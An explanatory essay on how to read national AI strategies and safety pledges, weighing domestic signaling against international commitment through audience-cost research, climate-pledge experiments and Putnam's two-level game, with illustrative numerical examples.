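# Reading national AI announcements as domestic signaling rather than international commitment

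## What governments announce about AI and whom they address

A national AI announcement is a public statement in which a government says what it plans to do about artificial intelligence, what it promises to do or refrain from doing, or how advanced its country already is. Governments began to publish such statements in large numbers in 2017. Canada released the first comprehensive national strategy in March of that year, according to Radu (2021) in *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*. In *Charting the AI Landscape*, Radu (2026) counted more than 80 countries with an official strategy by mid-2025.

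Each of these statements has readers at home and abroad, and governments choose their words with particular readers in mind. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). An analyst has to work out whom the government was addressing and whether it made any commitment that other states could hold it to.

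### Plans, pledges and claims

A strategy document sets out a government's plans for AI, including its priorities, funding, the ministries in charge and sometimes dates. A well-known example is China's Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017. Its drafters wanted AI to spread through society until it formed an "all-encompassing and ubiquitous intelligent environment", in the translation used in *Talking AI into Being*, a comparison of four countries' strategies (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021). More recent plans include America's AI Action Plan and China's AI Plus initiative, both of which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025) cited in a consensus text from a dialogue between American and Chinese delegations. The label "strategy" is loose. Bareis and Katzenbach included whatever a government had itself labeled and published as its AI strategy,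 such as a summary of a White House summit, a speech by the French president and a report by an expert group.

A safety pledge is a promise to do or refrain from something to limit the dangers of AI. In 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Malay Mail (2026) reported in May that little further cooperation had followed. Each side would find it hard to check what the other has built into its command systems.

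A capability claim is a statement about how good a country's models, chips or AI weapons already are. In the summary of a May 2018 White House summit with industry, officials wrote that "America has been the global leader in AI" and promised in the same sentence that the Trump administration would keep it so. The claim was already true or false when the summary was published, but outsiders can judge the promise, like any plan or pledge, only by what the government does later.

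### Who is listening

A government has reasons to care about each of its audiences, because each can help it or hurt it.

| Audience | What it can do for the government | What it can do to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, or party members where elections are not competitive | Keep the leaders in office; put up with costs such as lost jobs | Remove the leaders, or back their rivals |
| Ministries and local officials | Turn a plan into budgets, permits and projects | Delay, ignore the plan, or report progress that exists on paper |
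| Companies and investors | Build data centers, fund research, lend expertise | Invest elsewhere; lobby against rules |
| Allies | Share chips, research and intelligence; align their rules | Withhold all of these and make their own arrangements |
| Rivals | Match a promise of restraint | Tighten export controls or speed up their own programs |

The wording of an announcement often shows whom it is meant for. China's 2017 plan called for implementation "with a spirit of hammering nails", an instruction useful only to officials. Paltieli's *The political imaginary of National AI Strategies* identifies citizens as the readers, and argues that democratic governments use these documents to help people picture what a democracy with AI might look like.

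Mentioning a foreign country is poor evidence that a government is addressing it. China's AI plan describes AI as "a new focus of international competition". Germany's high-tech strategy warns that in this phase of digitalization "the fast beat the slow". The Pentagon's AI strategy lists weaker cohesion among allies as one consequence of failing to adopt AI. Bareis and Katzenbach read passages like these as arguments aimed at the home public, since spending on AI looks necessary if the nation is in a race.

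### Signals and commitments

Domestic signaling means making a public statement mainly to inform, reassure or mobilize an audience at home. An international commitment is a promise to other states, and the government would lose something by breaking it.

Two more terms concern how far a listener should believe what a government announces. Cheap talk is a statement that a government can make and abandon without consequence. A costly signal is a statement or act whose consequences would deter an insincere government from making it. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* gives the example of a used-car seller who praises a car's reliability but refuses to give a warranty. The praise is cheap talk. A warranty would be a costly signal, because the seller of a bad car would have to pay for repairs. Sellers can also reveal information by accident, for example by asking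 a price far below market value. A government might do the same by setting a grand objective in its AI plan with only a tiny budget.

Domestic signaling can have large consequences, as when a government publishes a plan to mobilize its provinces and then funds them. Foster (2020), in *Strategic Symbolic Politics*, studies a narrower category of public actions, those that are "both costless and inherently inconsequential" and that a politician takes in apparent support of some constituent. Certain executive orders are among the examples.

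When speaker and listener want the same outcome, the listener has good reason to believe even cheap talk. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows how a second listener changes what the first can believe, and the same logic applies easily to AI announcements. Suppose, for illustration, that a government gets a payoff of 3 if investors believe its claim that the country leads in AI. If only investors hear the claim, a government with weak models has the same reason to make it as a government with strong ones, so investors learn nothing from it.

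If the government claims strength in public, a rival that believes it will restrict chip exports. A weak country that depends on the rival's chips loses 5 from the restrictions, so claiming strength leaves it worse off (3 − 5 = −2) than keeping quiet. A strong country that makes most of its own chips loses only 1 and still comes out ahead (3 − 1 = 2). Because the rival is also listening, only the strong country will make the claim, so investors can believe it even though saying it does not itself lower a government's payoff.

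An extra audience can also make a government's statements less credible. Suppose a weak government would gain 2 units by admitting its weakness to an ally in private, because the ally would then send help. If it can speak only in public, and would gain 3 units from investors by boasting, it has a reason to boast instead. Neither the ally nor investors can then rely on what it says. An analyst therefore cannot judge the credibility of a public statement by looking at one audience alone.

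The same text can contain both a domestic signal and an international commitment. Germany's 2018 AI strategy mostly concerns German industry, research and citizens, but Radu highlights an action point on building up AI knowledge in developing countries through economic cooperation. The wording Radu quotes names no partner or sum of money, though, so a foreign government would struggle to point to a breach.

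It therefore makes more sense to judge each clause separately, by what the government would lose if it dropped the clause and who could penalize it for doing so. A budget law binds ministries to spend, and a purchase contract binds the state to a chip supplier. Either may be very hard to escape, but neither gives another government grounds for complaint. A signed promise to warn a named neighbor about AI accidents does, even if it appears in a document meant for voters at home.

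### What research on national strategies has found

Bareis and Katzenbach examined fourteen documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, most of them from 2017 to 2020. They focused on the reasoning rather than the measures listed, and found much the same argument in all four countries. Leaders present AI as an inevitable turning point in history. They tie it to international competition and present falling behind as a threat to the whole of society. They then describe the outcome as uncertain, with both hopes and dangers, and offer themselves as the people to steer it. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is somewhat inconsistent, because leaders can do little to steer a force that nobody can stop.

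Governments differ much more in the futures they describe than in their arguments for them. German officials wrote about manufacturing and ethical values, and President Macron about a humanist mission for France and Europe. The Trump administration focused on the American worker and the free market, whereas the Chinese government described AI as a means of keeping social order.

Bareis and Katzenbach's larger thesis is that strategies are performative, meaning that announcing a future helps bring it about. Governments attach money and rules to the vision, companies and researchers adjust to it, and changing course eventually becomes difficult. On this account, a strategy can have practical effects even if it promises nothing to other states. Bareis and Katzenbach add that leaders who make bold promises come under pressure to deliver and stake their reputation with industry and citizens, both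 of which are domestic audiences. The point about reputation also comes from earlier sociological work on technological expectations; Bareis and Katzenbach did not study what happened to any leader after a failed promise.

Radu's 2021 study examines how governments in twelve countries, from Canada to China, divide the work of governing AI between the state and private companies. The two worked together from the drafting stage onward. A Facebook executive contributed to Britain's AI plan, and a former chief executive of Nokia worked with the Finnish drafters. In South Korea, the responsible committee had 25 members from the private sector and five from the government. Industry representatives also generally held at least a third of the seats on the bodies that oversee AI policy.

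Radu found all twelve strategies vague about the concrete measures behind the roles that governments claimed for themselves, and could not find a clear indication of who makes the rules and for how long. She calls this "functional indetermination" and considers it deliberate. If she is right, it is harder to tell whom a strategy addresses. A passage that seems to court companies may have come from the companies. Vague wording also keeps a government's options open toward everybody, including foreign states, because it is hard to show that a government has broken a promise that names no actor or measure.

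The newer study, Radu's comparison of 25 countries, again found these mixed arrangements. It also found that, despite the language of a global race, only a minority of governments declared an ambition to lead on technical standards and domestic hardware, while most deferred to existing international standards.

Tran's *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reviews research on AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the data, infrastructure and technology it relies on. The review places the work of Bareis and Katzenbach, and that of Radu, in the same tradition as comparisons of American and Chinese policy thinking. Tran concludes that, in this tradition, policy texts are more reliable evidence of intentions and institutional logics than of implementation or social outcomes. This seems sound, but it rests on 72 references that Tran chose deliberately, without keeping the search history, so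 it is not a tally of the whole literature.

### What the texts leave out

According to Tran, an official announcement establishes that a body has a mandate, but finding out how the body has used it requires an evaluation or a record of decisions. Similarly, ethical language in a strategy is not by itself evidence that the people affected by an AI system have any influence.

Some researchers have looked in the plans themselves for signs that governments are serious. Gregory Dawson and colleagues read 34 plans, totaling more than 1,700 pages, and found governments far more aspirational than practical and inattentive to where the money would come from, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business in *How different countries view artificial intelligence* (2020). *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) presents a method for matching each goal with the policy instrument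 meant to achieve it. The more coherent strategies connect economic goals well to innovation funding, but strategies often match ethical goals poorly with regulation. Checking for these matches is a stricter test than reading for tone, but a listed funding program may never pay out any money, and a government may later fund what its plan left vague.

Results also depend on which document is chosen. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* places the United States in a growth-oriented group based on its 2025 Action Plan, but acknowledges that the thinner legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it in a different group. Both are formal American policy texts, but they serve different purposes.

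Other researchers compare the texts with outside data. *Interpreting national artificial intelligence plans* (Fatima, Desouza and colleagues, 2022) starts from the problem that plans that merely reflect national pride are hard to tell from plans that a government is carrying out, and checks each country against the resources that a strategy would need. *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (2026) compares a computer analysis of strategy texts from eleven Arab countries with the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. These comparisons can show that a plan is beyond a country's means. They measure whether a government could carry out its plan, which is easier to observe than whether it has started.

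## When breaking a public promise costs a leader support at home

A government that can carry out an announcement may still drop it, so other states want to know what its leader would lose by doing so. One possible loss is political support at home. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost when it results from publicly promising or threatening something and then not doing it. If audience costs are large, a speech written for voters can also bind a government abroad, because voters will punish the leader for going back on it. Otherwise, other states need another reason to believe the speech.

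The idea that breaking a public promise can cost a leader support at home comes from research on military crises, and most of the evidence still concerns threats of force. AI safety pledges are promises of restraint, so the evidence applies to them only partly.

### Fearon's argument

In a crisis, neither government knows whether the other would fight, and a leader's private word is weak evidence because a leader who was bluffing could say the same thing. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that making the statement publicly can make it more credible.

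In Fearon's model, each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment, and a leader who backs down loses more support the longer the public confrontation has lasted. A bluffing leader therefore does best to give up early, so the other government can infer that a leader who stays in is more likely to be serious. After a while, backing down may lose a leader so much support that even one who would have preferred to settle at the start now prefers to fight.

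In Fearon's model, observable military strength and interests have no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because both leaders took them into account when they entered it. The side whose home audience would punish a retreat more is always less likely to back down. Fearon expected democracies to have this advantage, and so to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states can.

*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) recounts one of Fearon's examples, President Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade of Cuba in 1962. By announcing the blockade on television, Kennedy made retreating more damaging to him politically, so the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev should have concluded that Kennedy was serious. The argument holds only if American voters were ready to punish a retreat and Khrushchev knew that they were.

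### A condition for keeping a promise

A simple condition captures the part of this argument that matters for promises. A leader keeps a promise to other states when

A + P ≥ G

where A is the audience cost, P is the harm that foreign governments would do in response to a breach, and G is what the leader would gain by breaking the promise.

Suppose that a government has promised a rival not to let AI systems launch cyberattacks without human approval, and that breaking the promise would bring it a benefit of 6 (an invented number).

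| Situation | A | P | A + P | What the leader does (G = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private promise, weak foreign penalty | 0 | 2 | 2 | Breaks it |
| Public promise, voters punish a breach | 5 | 2 | 7 | Keeps it |
| Private promise, strong foreign penalty | 0 | 7 | 7 | Keeps it |
| Public promise, voters reward a breach | −3 | 7 | 4 | Breaks it |

Going public makes the promise credible in the first pair of rows but undermines its credibility in the second. There, voters who dislike the rival approve when the leader breaks the promise, and this offsets part of a foreign penalty that would otherwise have been enough to deter a breach. An analyst therefore has to ask whether the home audience would punish a breach at all before asking how severely.

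The rival cannot see G, but the penalty can help it guess G from whether the government makes the promise. Suppose the rival responds to a promise with restraint that is worth 4 to the promising government and comes before any breach. An opportunistic government that stays silent and attacks gains 6. If it promises, benefits from the restraint and then attacks, it gets 10 minus the penalty, which is better than staying silent only if the penalty is below 4. A cautious government would gain only 1 from attacking, so it prefers to promise and keep its word, which gives it 4. If the penalty is 5, only the cautious government promises, so the rival can believe the promise. If the penalty is 2, both kinds of government promise, and the rival can't tell which one it faces.

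Leaders can partly choose the size of the penalty, or audience cost, for instance by making a promise in a televised address rather than in an annex, but a larger penalty is not always better. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, model a state that wants to deter an attack but may not be willing to fight. A large audience cost can keep an unwilling state from bluffing, or it can lock that state into fighting. Being locked in works very well if it deters every attacker, but if some attackers cannot be deterred, the state ends up in wars it would rather have avoided. With a small audience cost, unwilling states bluff, attackers test them, and some attackers meet a state that does fight. A defender can therefore be better off when the largest penalty it can create is smaller.

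Sawada and colleagues write about deterrence, but a safety pledge poses a similar danger. A president who has staked a career on pausing some kind of AI development may find it hard to resume after a rival has cheated. An escape clause would avoid this, though it would also give an insincere government an excuse to break the pledge.

### What people punish in experiments

Historical cases rarely show what would have happened if a leader had kept quiet. Tomz (2007) avoided this problem with a survey experiment on a hypothetical military crisis. Some respondents read that their president stayed out, while others read that the president threatened force and then backed down. Tomz assigned the versions at random, so the difference in approval between the two groups measures the audience cost. Respondents judged the president more harshly for backing down than for staying out.

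Tomz showed that audience costs exist, but not that they are large enough to change what a leader does. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that he had not compared them with how much support a leader would lose by going to war. A president may accept a loss of approval for retreating if a war would be even more unpopular. Trager and Vavreck ran two large experiments on representative samples and measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. In terms of the condition above, they measured part of G as well as A. In a literature review fifteen years later, Sawada and colleagues still find weaker evidence that audience costs are usually large enough to commit a leader than that they exist.

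Another problem is that the usual measure of audience costs compares a president who stays out with one who threatens force and backs down, and these differ in more than consistency because only the second made a threat. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, used an experiment to separate punishment for inconsistency from punishment for threatening force at all, which they call a belligerence cost. Suppose that 60 percent approve of staying out, 52 percent of threatening and following through, and 40 percent of threatening and backing down. The usual comparison gives an audience cost of 20 points, but only 12 of them (52 − 40) are for inconsistency. The other 8 (60 − 52) are for belligerence.

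Kertzer and Brutger concluded that traditional experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the reaction varies considerably with a leader's constituency. This is discouraging for AI pledges because a promise of restraint contains no threat, so voters can punish a leader who breaks it only for inconsistency, not for belligerence.

Even that part may have less to do with honesty than Fearon assumed. In his account, voters punish a retreat because it damages the nation's reputation. In *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, a 2019 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Nomikos and Sambanis argue that approval falls because people take a retreat as evidence of incompetence, and that earlier work overestimated audience costs. If they are right, a leader who can present a broken promise as a shrewd response to new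 circumstances may escape most of the penalty.

### The historical record

Historians and political scientists who looked for audience costs in real crises mostly found little evidence of them. Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any clear cases. Leaders avoided threats that would have left them no way out. The public cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matched earlier statements. It also cared about national honor whether or not the leader had made an explicit threat. The authoritarian governments being threatened did not reason about American voters in the way the theory requires. In the few cases where audience costs played even a secondary part, the public was already hawkish before any threat.

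Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence of audience costs in them. The Cuban missile crisis also gives the theory little support. Takei and colleagues report that, according to Trachtenberg, Khrushchev paid little serious attention to American domestic politics and that, according to Snyder and Borghard, he behaved as though he did not understand Kennedy's audience costs.

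Downes and Sechser (2012) challenged the statistical evidence that democracies make more effective threats. They found that the datasets behind this evidence contained few threats of any kind, and few successful ones by democracies. In a dataset built specifically to record threats, they found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

The main reply is that historical crises are a skewed sample. Takei and colleagues explain that if a government would clearly face a heavy penalty at home for backing down, its opponent should concede before a crisis starts. Researchers therefore study mainly crises in which the penalty was small or the opponent misread it, and so underestimate its effect. This objection is reasonable, but it also makes the theory hard to test against history, because successful audience costs would leave few crises to study.

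Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to deal with the problem by modeling how leaders anticipate each other. They estimated audience costs for 125 countries by finding the values that best reproduced the actual pattern of disputes between states. In their model, higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes because it expects to stand firm and the other side to give way. The estimates are reliable only if leaders calculate this way, which Snyder and Borghard doubt.

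The finding that leaders avoid unambiguous threats is probably the most relevant one for AI announcements. When national AI strategies are as vague as those Radu studied, a leader who breaks a promise made in one loses almost no support at home, however much voters value consistency.

### Leaders who face no competitive elections

Fearon expected home audiences to be less able to punish authoritarian leaders. Weeks (2008) replied that other members of the elite can punish a leader as effectively as voters can, if they have the incentive and ability to act together and foreign governments can see that the leader is at risk. In a statistical analysis of military disputes, most kinds of autocracy generated audience costs as effectively as democracies did.

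Ordinary citizens can matter too. Jessica Chen Weiss studied how the Chinese government handles nationalist protests against foreign countries. Allowing these protests is risky because the crowd may turn on leaders who then make concessions. Allowing a protest can therefore signal resolve, while banning one can signal that Beijing wants to compromise.

In survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, run in three waves in 2014 and 2015 and based partly on Tomz's scenario, researchers found that empty threats reduced approval of leaders in China too. Weiss and Dafoe (2019) also found that Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force. But the same respondents approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that leaders did not carry out. A leader who wants approval at home without a commitment abroad therefore has reason to make tough but vague statements.

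Chinese leaders may also be able to limit public disapproval of a broken commitment by how they justify it. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) used a 2015 survey experiment to test how Chinese respondents reacted to different justifications for backing down in a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Threatening economic sanctions instead of force, invoking China's peaceful identity, accepting United Nations mediation and stressing the economic cost of war could all help calm public opinion. American military threats could backfire by hardening it. A foreign government judging how hard it would be for Beijing to back down should therefore consider which justifications are still available as well as how forcefully officials have spoken.

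A penalty at home works as a signal only if foreigners notice it. Takei and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with 1,404 Americans. Respondents read about a fictional Country A that objected to an American military base in a neighboring country. In one version, its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. In the other, the leader made no threat. The researchers also varied whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship, then asked whether its people would approve of how their leader had handled the situation.

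Respondents expected an empty threat to lower a leader's approval by 27.1 percentage points in a democracy and 30.0 points in a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.579). A threat also raised the share who thought Country A was likely to attack by similar amounts, 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship. Takei and colleagues conclude that democratic and autocratic leaders can both effectively bind themselves by making threats.

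That may be slightly too strong. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the margin of error on the gap between the regimes at about ten points either way, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. The respondents were also members of the public judging an invented country, whereas governments rely on officials and specialists who know the real country.

*Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* draws on a survey of 799 international affairs experts in the Indo-Pacific region, Britain and the United States. After reading about Chinese public opinion in a hypothetical crisis, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than those in six Indo-Pacific countries to raise their estimate of China's resolve. But Chinese publicity was more likely to push the experts toward standing firm and a military response than toward caution. This suggests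 that a foreign government can believe a signal and still refuse to give way.

Özdemir (2025), in *Split signals of credibility*, comes closer to Fearon's original expectation. Using 1,491 observations of country pairs between 1816 and 2014, he finds signs of higher audience costs in democracies than in autocracies. He also finds that hostility between rival political camps weakens the credibility of democratic threats, presumably because a leader's own supporters will forgive a retreat. But he infers audience costs from whether the threatened state complied or retaliated, and takes his disputes from one of the datasets that Downes and Sechser criticized. For a present-day government, the finding on polarization is perhaps more useful than the comparison between democracies and autocracies.

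### Promises to hold back

A threat is a government's warning that it will act against another state, usually unless that state does something. An assurance is a promise to hold back. Leaders tend to look weak when they abandon a threat but may look strong when they abandon an assurance, particularly if the other state is unpopular at home. Evidence that voters punish empty threats therefore does not show that they would punish a government for breaking an assurance such as an AI safety pledge.

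*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) was among the first studies to test whether breaking a public promise costs a leader support at home. It compared a president who retreats from a threat with one who promises to stay out of a foreign conflict and then enters it. Americans disapproved of both, which suggested that people value consistency in general. But *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports that when the experiment was repeated in July and August 2021, respondents again punished the president who backed out of a threat but were no less supportive of one who broke a promise to stay out than of one who had behaved consistently.

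The replication does not prove that voters are indifferent to broken assurances. The penalty may depend on the period or the context, according to its discussion section. But analysts have little evidence for assuming a positive A for every public promise of restraint.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a powerful state can more easily ignore its promises. A strong state therefore needs a reputation for restraint. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* describes a related dilemma, in which steps that strengthen a state's threat undermine its promise not to carry it out. A government that boasts of leading the world in military AI and promises in the same speech to use it sparingly may face this problem.

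In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the theory to AI, asking how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that a public vow would be enough. American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the country that broke it, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer need those dealings. The gain from breaking the promise could also be enormous.

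In the condition above, A may be close to zero or negative, P may shrink as the technology improves, and G may grow. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country also loses something by ruling through fear when it could have prospered with its reputation intact. They also note that rivals may be unsure whether such an advantage is possible at all, and then a modest increase in trust could be enough to prevent a war. These arguments are theoretical, and Patell and Guest did not test how voters would react.

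They do cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible, but that experiment measured a penalty imposed by foreigners rather than by the leader's own public. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military buildup. Half were also told that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All then said how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

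Learning about the earlier commitment reduced the share who would believe China by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was 5 points and not statistically significant. The result supports a positive P for broken assurances, at least toward a rival, but does not show whether Chinese or Japanese citizens would punish their own leaders. It is also limited as evidence about P because respondents were not measurably less willing to work with either government, so a country might lose some credibility without losing much cooperation.

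### Climate pledges as a comparison for AI

No published experiment appears to have tested how voters react when a leader breaks an AI pledge. Recent surveys cover related questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines which kinds of AI regulation people prefer, and *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) examines public support for military AI in nine countries. But someone who favors a rule on AI may still be unwilling to vote against a leader who breaks a promise to follow it.

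Climate targets are the closest comparison, since governments announce them voluntarily and no international body can force compliance. *Do Pledges Bind?* (Casler, Clark and Zucker, 2024) reports three experiments in the United States. In the first, 2,013 people chose between hypothetical candidates who differed in many respects. Candidates who said they would miss the American target under the Paris climate agreement lost six percentage points of expected vote share. The loss was 13 points among Democrats, while Republicans slightly preferred these candidates.

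In the second experiment, 1,232 adults judged a president who had inherited a climate pledge. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval averaged 0.74 if the president's policies kept the United States on track to meet its pledge and other large emitters were on track too. It fell to 0.25 if the president's policies prevented the country from meeting its pledge while the others met theirs. If the others also failed, approval was slightly higher, at 0.31. Voters might likewise judge a broken AI pledge more leniently if they believe that rivals are cheating.

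These large effects combine reactions to the missed climate target with reactions to the weaker climate policies that usually accompany it. The third experiment, with about 2,000 people, held the policies constant. Everyone read about a president who supported renewable energy, and some also read that independent monitors thought the country much more likely to meet its pledge as a result. This added information raised approval by only 0.037. That probably understates the penalty for an open breach, since nobody in the comparison group learned that the country would miss its target. Still, it suggests that much of the reaction in the second experiment came from people who wanted the policy itself. If so, an AI pledge would bind a leader mainly where voters already care about AI safety.

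Foreign criticism can increase the support a leader loses at home for breaking a promise. Tingley and Tomz found in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* that shaming by other countries increased Americans' support for complying with the Paris Agreement. The domestic and foreign penalties are therefore not entirely separate. Foreign pressure can also backfire, however, as Quek and Johnston found with American military threats against China.

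Voters also have to find out about a breach. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum, 2010) argues that audience costs therefore require a free press. Casler and colleagues assume that voters can learn from outside monitors whether a country is on course, and expect the penalty to weaken when pledges are less precise. The American climate pledge of 2021 was to cut net emissions to 50 to 52 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. A promise to keep humans in control of military AI has no such numerical target, and the relevant systems are likely to be secret. If voters had only an even chance of discovering a breach, the expected audience cost in the table's second row would fall from 5 to 2.5. Adding the foreign penalty of 2 gives a total of 4.5, so a leader who stood to gain 6 would break the promise.

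## How home politics shapes what a government can promise abroad

A leader may intend to keep a promise and still fail because a legislature, ministry or company refuses to do its part. Other governments know this, so before they believe an announcement, they want to know who else has to agree to it. These domestic groups also influence what a leader is willing to say and whether the leader says it publicly or privately.

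### Two negotiations at once

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international talks as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators from different governments bargain to reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents at home decide whether to accept it. In practice the levels overlap, since negotiators consult people at home beforehand and drop proposals they expect constituents to reject.

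Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic process, formal or informal, that a government needs in order to endorse or carry out an international agreement. A two-thirds vote in the United States Senate is one example. Trade unions that refuse to cooperate with an austerity program agreed with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have, in this sense, refused to ratify it. Ratification need not be democratic. Japan's military, for example, had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty in 1930.

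A country's win-set consists of all the agreements that would get enough support at home in a yes-or-no decision. Constituents compare the proposed deal with no agreement, rather than with a better deal they can imagine. An agreement between two governments can therefore last only if it lies in both win-sets.

A government may break an agreement because its leader could keep it but chooses not to (voluntary defection), or because the leader wants to keep it but cannot win approval at home (involuntary defection). During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of calculating import duties, but Congress did not approve the change. In the mid-1980s, German officials feared that President Reagan would be unable to deliver any budget deficit cut he promised, however sincere he was.

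The audience costs and foreign penalties discussed in the previous section can deter only voluntary defection. A heavy penalty gives a leader a reason to try harder to get a deal approved, but the leader may still lack the votes. It can be hard for outsiders to tell voluntary from involuntary defection, because a leader who has lost interest in a deal can blame the legislature. One useful clue is whether the leader gave up anything to get the deal approved, for example by granting favors to undecided lawmakers.

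### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

What a government can promise abroad depends first on what people at home would lose without an agreement. Putnam expected small countries with open economies to accept more agreements than self-sufficient countries such as the United States, where most citizens lose little when talks fail. By the same reasoning, a country that depends on foreign chips should be more willing to accept an AI agreement than one that makes its own.

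Disagreement at home can also enlarge a win-set. Suppose a government could agree to joint tests of whether AI models help with cyberattacks, or to joint tests of whether they help with biological weapons. Among its constituents, 45 percent want only the cyber tests and would rather have no agreement than the biological ones. Another 45 percent have the opposite view, and the remaining 10 percent would accept either. Each proposal then has 55 percent support against no agreement, so both are in the win-set. If 90 percent wanted only the cyber tests, the country would be more united, but its negotiators could accept only those tests.

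Disagreement is less helpful when people want the same thing and differ only in how much they would risk to get it. This is common in arms control, where hardly anybody complains that a treaty cuts the other side's weapons too deeply. Hard-liners then simply make ratification less likely. Publicity often strengthens them because it draws in people who are not worried about the talks failing. This is why many diplomats prefer to negotiate in secret.

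Institutions also affect the win-set, the range of deals a government could get approved at home. A two-thirds rule makes it smaller than a simple majority rule would, and a disciplined governing party makes it larger. In the European Union, a deal may need the consent of member governments that each have their own home audience.

Negotiators can also change a win-set. President Carter's staff offered public works projects to win over undecided senators before the vote on the Panama Canal Treaty. A concession from abroad works the same way. Putnam points out that its total value to the country matters less than whether it reaches the people whose votes are in doubt.

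Pressure from abroad can even help a leader do something he already wanted to do. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to an economic stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan agreed to make new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and the United States agreed to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a strong minority already favored the policy that foreigners were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt posed as reluctant but, according to his closest advisers, "let himself be pushed." The governments carried out nearly all of the package.

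Putnam expected foreign pressure to backfire more often when it comes from an adversary. In AI diplomacy between the United States and China, supporters of a safety rule in one country may therefore be worse off if the other is seen to demand it.

Overlapping win-sets do not guarantee an agreement, because the leader can veto it. In 1919 perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and Britain and France could also have accepted those reservations. President Wilson refused them, and the treaty failed.

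### A bargain over testing AI models

Suppose Country X and Country Y are negotiating how strictly to test advanced AI models before release, on a scale from 0 (no joint testing) to 100 (inspectors from both countries must approve every model). X's legislature would accept anything up to 50. Y's security officials would accept anything from 40 up, because they think weaker testing would reveal secrets about Y's models without adding enough safety to make up for it. The win-sets overlap only between 40 and 50.

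Now suppose X's leader won the last election by promising "no new rules." X's companies already run tests equivalent to 30 on the scale, so the leader's party will vote against anything stricter. X's win-set now ends at 30, which is 10 points below the least Y will accept. Agreement is now impossible, although neither the technology nor Y's position has changed.

| Limit on X's leader at home | Strictest testing X can ratify | Weakest testing Y can ratify | Possible agreements | Halfway point |
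|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the legislature's own views | 50 | 40 | 40 to 50 | 45 |
| A law against tests that delay a product launch | 46 | 40 | 40 to 46 | 43 |
| A campaign promise of "no new rules" | 30 | 40 | None | None |

The campaign promise was purely domestic signaling, but it determined what X could later offer Y. An analyst who concludes that a statement is for the home audience therefore still has to ask which future agreements it rules out.

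If X's leader signed an agreement at 45 anyway and the party voted it down, that would be an involuntary defection. Y might prevent it by offering something the doubtful lawmakers want, such as lower tariffs on goods from their districts. X's leader might also argue that joint testing is an exchange of results from tests companies already run, and so not a new rule. That argument is easier to make the vaguer the original promise was.

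### When a weak position at home helps abroad

In the second row of the table, a legal limit moves the halfway point from 45 to 43, closer to what X wants. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator who visibly cannot concede more may get a better deal than one who can, and Putnam built on this idea. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly told the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable. If the limit is too strict, as in the third row, the two sides have nothing to agree on.

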